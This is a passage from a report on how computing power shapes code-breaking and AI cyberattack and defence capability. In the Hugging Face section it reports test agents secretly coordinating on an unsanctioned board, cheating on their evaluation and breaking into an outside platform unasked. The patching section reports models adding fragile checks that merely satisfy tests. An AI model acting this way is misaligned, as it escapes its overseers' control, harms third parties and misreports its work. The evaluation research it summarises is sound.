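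In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues made a similar estimate for Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. Its security depends on a different problem, the discrete logarithm, which a version of the number field sieve can also solve. Most of the computation depends only on a large prime number, and many servers used the same prime, so an attacker could do that part once and then break individual connections with little extra computation.

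Adrian and colleagues estimated that the shared work for a 1,024-bit prime would take about 45 million core-years, and that breaking each connection after that would take 30 core-days. They thought a government could spend a few hundred million dollars on special hardware that would do the shared work in a year. Breaking the most common prime would have exposed connections to 18% of the top million secure websites, and breaking a second prime would have exposed connections to 66% of one common kind of VPN server.

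The 2015 estimate of the computing required was probably too high. In 2019, the team that went on to factor RSA-250 solved the same problem for a 795-bit prime in about 3,100 core-years. Scaling that up with the sieve formula gives 1.7 million core-years for 1,024 bits, about a twenty-seventh of the 2015 figure. The lower figure strengthens the warning about 1,024-bit keys.

### Better methods of attack

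Factoring methods have improved slowly, but a new method can suddenly make other codes insecure. SIKE was a candidate in an earlier competition run by the US standards agency NIST. A new attack broke it in an hour on a laptop, a speedup that no growth in hardware could have provided.

AI models can now find such methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature system that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate NIST standard. HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover a private key, an attacker has to find how to match two lattices of the same shape. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who wasn't an expert in lattices, found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice that shortens this search.

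The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The estimated effects on the two larger key sizes are from The Hacker News (2026), and the estimate for the smallest is from Anthropic. The last column shows how long an attacker would have to wait for the same gain from hardware that doubles in speed every nine months.

| Version | Work before | Work after | Equivalent hardware growth |
|---|---|---|---|
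| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 20 years |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 32 years |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 80 years |

The two larger versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic, and nobody had deployed it.

Anthropic's attack on AES had much less effect. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, which scrambles the data seven times instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. Hardware growth would give the same speedup in six or seven years. The attacker would need the encrypted forms of 2^105 messages of their own choosing, and the attack doesn't work on full AES.

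The most important effect of large computers on codes may therefore be indirect, through the AI models that developers train and run on them. At $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours, or about two minutes of Colossus 2's capacity in late November. The owner of such a machine could run thousands of searches of that size a month, although most might find nothing. People would also struggle to check the results. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because researchers could run it, but two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

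### Quantum computers

Quantum computers use quantum bits (qubits) to process information differently from the machines in the TOP500, and they have a large advantage only on certain problems. Growth in peak FLOP/s doesn't help to predict when a useful quantum computer will exist.

Factoring is one of those problems. With Shor's 1994 algorithm, the work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. Moving from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit RSA makes factoring about four million times as hard for an ordinary computer, but only about three times as hard for a quantum one. Shor's algorithm also breaks Diffie-Hellman.

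Quantum computers running Shor's algorithm have so far factored only tiny numbers. *Quantum Woof* (Gutmann and Neuhaus, 2025) lists 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, followed by a failed attempt at 35 in 2019. It separately lists announcements about much larger numbers, including one of 6,000 digits in 2020. However, the estimated size of the machine needed to break 2,048-bit RSA has fallen quickly, from 20 million qubits in 2019 to under a million in 2025, according to estimates cited by Project Eleven, a quantum security company. That drop came from better methods too, so the lack of progress in factoring is weak evidence that RSA is safe for decades.

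Symmetric ciphers are in much less danger. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching keys, needs about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key. But the steps have to run one after another, and splitting the search among 100 machines makes it only ten times faster. Anyone who wants more protection can use a 256-bit AES key.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should also resist attacks by quantum ones. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make them efficient. Cryptographers have long wondered whether those patterns also help attackers.

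On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial. For a lattice made of a fixed number of structured blocks of size *n*, the time grows like *n* to a power proportional to log *n*. As a simplified example, *n*^(log₂ *n*) rises from 2^64 to 2^81 when *n* goes from 256 to 512. An exponential running time of 2^*n* would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

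Despite the attack's slower growth rate, CIRG estimates that at the sizes people use, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, vastly more than the attacks already known. The standards also get stronger by adding blocks while *n* stays fixed at 256, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to how they scale.

Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. CIRG also mentions separate attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and take only slightly less than exponential time.

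The panel expects others to improve Anthropic's attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. The HAWK attack is a reason to take that possibility seriously, though HAWK relied on a newer and more specialized problem than ML-KEM does.

### The move to post-quantum cryptography

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. It also suggests choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move.

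Ryan's advice sounds more relaxed. He tells people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a bigger risk than the new attack. That is compatible with NIST's position, which mainly concerns people who still depend on older systems. But he also tells people who are planning to adopt the standards to watch for further guidance, and waiting is risky because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. Replacing the systems that keep messages secret is therefore more urgent than replacing those that produce signatures, since a future forger can't interfere with a connection that has already ended.

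Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order from June gives the most important systems until 2030 to switch to quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys and until 2031 for signatures. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole switch. The National Security Agency (NSA) suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for some systems that can't switch yet. That would help against ordinary computers but hardly at all against quantum ones.

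On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the systems. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticizes this secrecy and argues that the government should brief cryptographers and allow them to talk. The estimates given here for breaking AES and RSA assume the best published attacks, so an undisclosed method could make them easier to break than estimated.

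## How does computing power become AI cyberattack capability?

Attackers more often exploit flaws in software or hardware than break encryption, which they rarely need to do. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, let them take over a system or read data they shouldn't see. AI models can now find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help. Computing power affects how well they do this in two ways. Developers can use it to train more capable models, and anyone with access to a finished model can use it to run the model for longer or run more copies.

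### Cyber skills in successive models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. The hardest ones would usually need a person with at least ten years of cybersecurity experience.

No model could complete an expert-level cyber task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In later AISI results reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4, released about a month before GPT-5.5, scored 52.4%.

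AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software tasks, but with an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. In November 2025, it estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9× growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

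The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. For most tasks, AISI used experts' guesses about how long the work would take instead of timing someone doing it.

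AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, because capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time and a real attack involves many steps in sequence. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows results with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It includes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

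| Model | Released | Average steps completed (of 32) | Full attacks (of 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Leading US models as of July 2026 | – | 28.5 | 6–7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because it has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it a way in, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

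Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, instead uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws in its FrontierCyber test, which has 226 challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study Irregular did with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices. On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

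However, neither model solved any of the challenges in Irregular's hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Despite the general improvement, its score for evading detection was almost the same as its predecessor's, at 52% compared with 51%. This matters because an attacker on a defended network has to avoid being caught.

### How much of the improvement comes from bigger training runs?

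Outsiders can't calculate how much cyber ability a tenfold larger training run would add, because these models' training compute is unpublished. But as with METR's software tasks, larger runs probably explain only part of the improvement, since cyber time horizons grew 5.9× a year on AISI's trend while the largest known training run grew only about 1.7×.

Some of the improvement clearly came after pretraining. The second version of Mythos Preview that AISI received completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the first version. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a more direct example. It has better cyber skills than GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that it "uses the same base model" and that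 every gain came from post-training.

Post-training and the experiments behind it also take a lot of computing power, so a large machine is still useful to a developer. But its peak speed poorly predicts how good a model trained on it will be at hacking.

Developers may also make models better at hacking without trying to. AISI has suggested that attack skills could be a byproduct of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI. If so, almost any large training run for a general-purpose model could make it better at cyberattacks.

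AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Running a model for longer

A model attacks a system by repeatedly trying something, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each cycle uses tokens, so a token limit effectively limits how long the model can keep trying. Evaluators used to set low limits because older models soon got stuck and extra tokens made little difference. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token limit.

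AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 18 points for each tenfold increase. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

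McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined where the gains level off. They used results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models learned whether they had succeeded, but got no hints about partial progress. To measure how fast success was still rising at the limit, the researchers calculated

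g = (success at the full budget − success at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The gain, g, is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if the success rate rose from 70% at 25 million tokens to 72% at 50 million, g would be 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points. The researchers counted a curve as level when g was below 1.

By that standard, none of the ten models had leveled off at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably lacked the skills to go further, and the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. So more tokens help most when a model is good enough to make progress but hasn't yet finished the task.

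Cyber tasks seem to benefit more from extra tokens than many other tasks do. On medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, and in hacking it usually can, because an attempt to break into a system either works or doesn't.

### What a larger budget is worth

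AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain in hours of human work. For the best recent models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. The horizon grew about sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, or about 4.5-fold for each tenfold increase in tokens.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, model improvements would take about ten months to lengthen the horizon 4.5-fold, so using ten times the tokens is worth roughly ten months of model progress. This comparison is rough, partly because the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, which is estimated at 12 hours.

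The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which cuts the doubling time by more than a third. A low budget limits newer models the most, because they are better at using extra tokens and can attempt longer tasks.

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need, and fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would need about 5 to 10 times the tokens. AISI also gives a steeper rule of thumb, in which an hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a week takes billions. The Last Ones, a task representing 20 hours of human work, fits the power law better, since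 the first successful attempts needed at least 30 million tokens.

Token budgets of this size are cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a capture-the-flag task cost about $10 on average and at most $60. An attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### Making more attempts

An attacker can also spend the extra compute on separate attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

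1 − (1 − p)^k

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is 10%, it would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. A model with a 60% chance on each attempt would need three. Someone with the weaker model could therefore match the stronger one on this task by making about seven times as many attempts.

Extra attempts can't make up for a skill that a model lacks completely, because p is then zero. Attempts by the same model are also likely to fail for the same reasons, so the formula is probably too optimistic. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders, who could then block the rest. Having many copies helps more when each one attacks a different target.

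To find the best way to use compute, Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the token budget for each attempt is very small, this cost is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more of the tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Once it starts rising, it is cheaper to start a new attempt than to continue the old one.

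### How many agents could one site run?

Since generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter (many large models use only some of their parameters at a time), the number of agents a site can run at once is at most

peak speed × utilization / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

A site with one million H100e has an 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If utilization is 10%, it does 2 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s. An agent that uses a model with 10^11 active parameters and generates 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the site can run about ten million such agents.

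Together they would process about a billion tokens a second, enough for around 860,000 attempts at The Last Ones every day at 100 million tokens per attempt.

The result changes in proportion to each assumption. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cut the number to one million, and agents that generated only 20 tokens a second would raise it to 50 million.

The formula ignores several practical limits, of which memory is probably the most important. At 8 bits per parameter, 10^11 parameters take up 100 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be spread over several chips. To generate 100 tokens a second, those chips must read the 100 gigabytes 100 times a second, or 10 terabytes a second. One H100 can read only about 3.35 terabytes a second. The site can still run efficiently if a group of chips serves many agents each time it reads the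 model, but the group then needs enough memory for all of those agents at once.

Each agent needs its own memory because the chips store the results of processing its earlier text instead of repeating that work for every new token. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations take up so much of a chip's fast memory that operators have to move some of this data to slower storage and back.

The formula also counts only the tokens that agents write, although they read far more. Epoch AI models requests from agents as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output. If the chips had to process all that input from scratch, the site could run only about 380,000 agents with the smaller input or 78,000 with the larger. Storing the results of earlier processing avoids much of this work but uses more memory.

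An attack also needs ordinary computers to run the agents' tools, and internet connections to reach the targets. A site's owner would have to take the chips away from training and paying customers. But agents spend some time waiting for tools to finish, and the chips can serve other agents meanwhile.

### Checking the estimate

Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test directly measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed, by replaying recorded sessions of real agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, on this test, an Nvidia H200 served 1.4 agents and the newer GB300 served 57.5.

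An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so a site with a million H200s has one million H100e. It could run about 1.4 million agents, a seventh of the estimate. A GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so a site with 400,000 GB300s also has one million H100e, but it could run about 23 million agents.

The second result is higher than ten million partly because the agents in the test can be slower than the formula assumed. One of Forkast's targets is 20 tokens a second, and at that speed the formula would allow 50 million agents. The number of agents also depends on the model's size. So ten million is reasonable to within about a factor of ten, but it is an upper limit only for the assumed model, speed and utilization.

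*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced worldwide over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. If each H100e could run ten agents, the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could already run 200 million. The simple formula therefore probably overestimates how many agents can run on the best models.

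The large difference between the H200 and the GB300 also means that growth in peak FLOP/s understates how quickly the capacity to run agents is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6×. Each unit of 8-bit computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, mostly because of newer chips. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

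At 4.6× a year, capacity would grow tenfold in about 18 months. If all of that growth went into longer attempts, time horizons for cyber tasks would grow about 4.5-fold. AISI's trend for better models implies about 14-fold growth over the same period. Better models have therefore mattered more than added capacity, although more capacity would also allow more attacks at once.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

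In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attacks carried out with its Claude models and attributed them with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the group breached only a small number of its targets.

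The campaign would have needed little computing power even on generous assumptions. Suppose the attackers made 100 attempts on each of the 30 organizations and used 100 million tokens per attempt. At $85 per attempt, this would have cost about $255,000. By the formula above, a site with one million H100e could run all 3,000 attempts in about five minutes.

The attackers also didn't need a large machine of their own, because they used a model that Anthropic ran for its customers. That made the campaign easier to start but also let Anthropic discover and stop it.

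### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for six days.

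The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Willison, who writes about AI software. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says the agents used the board between July 7 and 13 to help each other cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cooperation, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

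These agents would also have needed only a small part of a large site. The formula gives about 120 H100e for 1,200 agents. At the measured rate of 1.4 agents per chip, they would need about 860 H200s, which is less than 0.1% of a site with a million H100e. OpenAI's models may need more hardware than these estimates assume, but even ten times as much would be under 1% of the site.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
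|---|---|---|
| Made public | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who directed the attack | People, with AI doing 80–90% of the work | No one; the agents organized themselves |
| Scale | About 30 targets | About 700 attacking agents, one main target |
| Outcome | A small number of organizations breached | Break-in succeeded |
| Source of the computing power | Anthropic's service for customers | OpenAI's own test |

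The number of agents may have mattered at Hugging Face, because the agents shared what they found over several days. But any company with thousands of AI chips could easily run 700 agents. Both attacks depended more on a capable model than on an enormous computer to run it.

### How long does a developer's lead last?

A large machine could still matter if it let its owner train a model that nobody else could match. But open-weight models have followed the best closed ones fairly closely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that they were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

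If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind has a time horizon about 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. That's a real disadvantage, but it lasts less than a year. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither got as far as the best closed models.

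An average lag can hide larger gaps in particular skills. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether models could turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. CAISI (2026) reports that the leading US models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. AISI also warns that the lag it measured doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large steps forward.

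A more recent result suggests this gap is closing. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. The two tests used different browsers and conditions, so they aren't directly comparable. But the later one shows that an open-weight model can now carry out a serious attack on a small budget.

Safeguards make the lag more important. CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore get more help from a slightly weaker model with few restrictions than from the best model with effective safeguards.

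*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that governments put too much weight on access to particular models. It accepts that restrictions delay some attacks, but points out that the software around a model also has a large effect on its success. The paper argues that this matters even if the typical attacker can do nothing without a frontier model, because policy is mainly aimed at state-backed groups and organized criminals, who can build good software themselves, and because others can use such software once someone publishes it.

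That reply is convincing for well-funded groups, but it doesn't show that the model is unimportant. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, and better software might not close that gap. A lead of a few months could also be very useful to an attacker who finds important flaws before anyone else, or to a defender who fixes them first.

### What else limits an attacker?

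An attacker with a capable model and plenty of computing power still has to get into the target's network. AISI's simulated attacks begin after that point, so they leave out a step where an attack can fail. The attacker also has to choose targets worth breaking into, avoid detection and make use of what the agents find. In the espionage campaign, people still did 10–20% of the work. If each attack needs an hour of a skilled person's time, a site that can run ten million agents doesn't help much unless the attacker has thousands of such people or can do without them.

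The Hugging Face agents needed no such help, which suggests that the need for human direction is shrinking. They were unusual attackers, though, because their goal was to do well on a test, whereas a spy has to recognize which stolen documents matter and a criminal has to turn access into money.

So far, better models haven't led to an obvious rise in attacks on the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, and the survey would miss most attacks on companies and governments, including espionage that the victims haven't noticed.

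## What does the same computing power give defenders?

Defenders can use the same models and chips as attackers to find and fix flaws first. More computing power helps most with finding flaws, less with writing fixes, and hardly at all with getting them installed. AI now finds flaws faster than people can deal with them.

### Testing with generated inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes and open the result in an image viewer. If the altered file makes the viewer run code that no earlier file did, the fuzzer keeps the file and alters it further. A crash often points to a memory error, such as writing past the end of the space the program reserved. An attacker may be able to use such an error to take control of the program.

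Fuzzing tests are independent, so ten times as many processors can run ten times as many tests at once. In 2020, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs and found that ten times as many machines find the same flaws about ten times faster. But they also found that finding steadily more new flaws in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines. If each doubling of machines adds five flaws to a week's results, adding 50 takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many machines.

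Very few inputs reach the flaws that remain. Suppose a program runs its faulty code only if a file contains one particular 4-byte value. A processor core that runs 10,000 tests a second could try every such value in five days, but trying every 8-byte value would take it 58 million years. Modern fuzzers can get around simple checks like this one, but not every complicated condition.

Fuzzers also need a visible failure, so they usually miss a flaw that shows one customer another customer's records without causing an error. Most fuzzing runs on general-purpose processors, so a site full of AI chips doesn't directly speed it up.

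### AI code review

A language model can read a program's code, work out which value the program expects and write an input that contains it. It can then run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real. It can also spot logic mistakes that never cause a crash. With more compute, it can read more code and test more suspected flaws.

The US military research agency DARPA tested automatic systems that combine these methods in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition. The results below come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

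| | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 |
| Real flaws found (not planted) | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Code analyzed | 54 million lines |
| Total spent on computing | $359,000 |
| Cost per successful task | about $152 |

DARPA gives the success rates as 86% for finding flaws and 68% for patching them, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The 86% and 68% are based on 63 challenges. Using the presentation's count of 70 planted flaws lowers them to 77% and 61%.

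Finding a flaw cost more than $152, because a team could also succeed at a task by submitting a patch or a correct report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws found gives about $5,000 each, not counting the work of building the systems. That is still cheap, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

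Of the $359,000 total, only $82,000 went to language models and the rest went to ordinary computing. At $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would rent Colossus 2, at its late-November size, for about seven minutes. A shortage of large machines therefore isn't what stops defenders from doing this.

DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for using their systems on important software. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, so DARPA paid at most $17,000 in prize money per flaw.

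### Automatic patching

To patch a flaw automatically, a model proposes a change to the code, and the system rebuilds the program and retries the input that triggered the flaw. It also runs the program's usual tests to check that everything else still works. More compute lets the model try more patches, but a patch can pass every test without fixing the underlying mistake.

Researchers at the password company 1Password found many patches of this kind when they asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They varied the instructions and the way the models worked, including by giving them repeated feedback from a checking tool. Both models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behavior. They often closed only some of the routes to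 the flaw, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests.

The researchers conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. That's probably too pessimistic as a general rule, because they chose hard cases and newer models have since come out. DARPA's finalists did much better on planted flaws but patched none of the six real flaws they found in C programs, so experienced engineers still need to check automated patches.

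### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so they can search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives a running count of this open-source work.

| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 |
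|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this review, so those 3,225 may include false alarms.

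The security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* why 217 and 629 are so different. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The 217 includes only ledger entries with the status "fixed". He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither figure includes flaws that Glasswing's partner companies fix in their own products. According to Anthropic, one partner, Palo Alto Networks, put more than five times as many patches as usual into a release.

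The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes between early September and November. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). So fixing probably hasn't stalled as badly as VulnCheck's count suggests, although outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's number.

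The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched has also risen, from 6% in May, based on figures quoted by Openwall (2026), to 12% in November. Even so, at 208 fixes every eight weeks, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would take more than three years, and Anthropic keeps adding new ones.

### The work left for people

The quality of the reports varies a lot. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way.

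Accurate reports take time to deal with too. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing software, describes receiving 372 reports in one email. He spotted no false alarms, but he looks after more than a million lines of code as a hobby, and the project's rules call for fixing known flaws within 24 hours. At an hour each, the fixes would take more than nine working weeks. Even with over 100 developers, Mozilla took about two months to ship 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found in the Firefox browser.

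### A record year for flaws

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 monthly update, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits language models for the high number. Before June, it averaged about 100 fixes a month, according to research by Talos, Cisco's security unit (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

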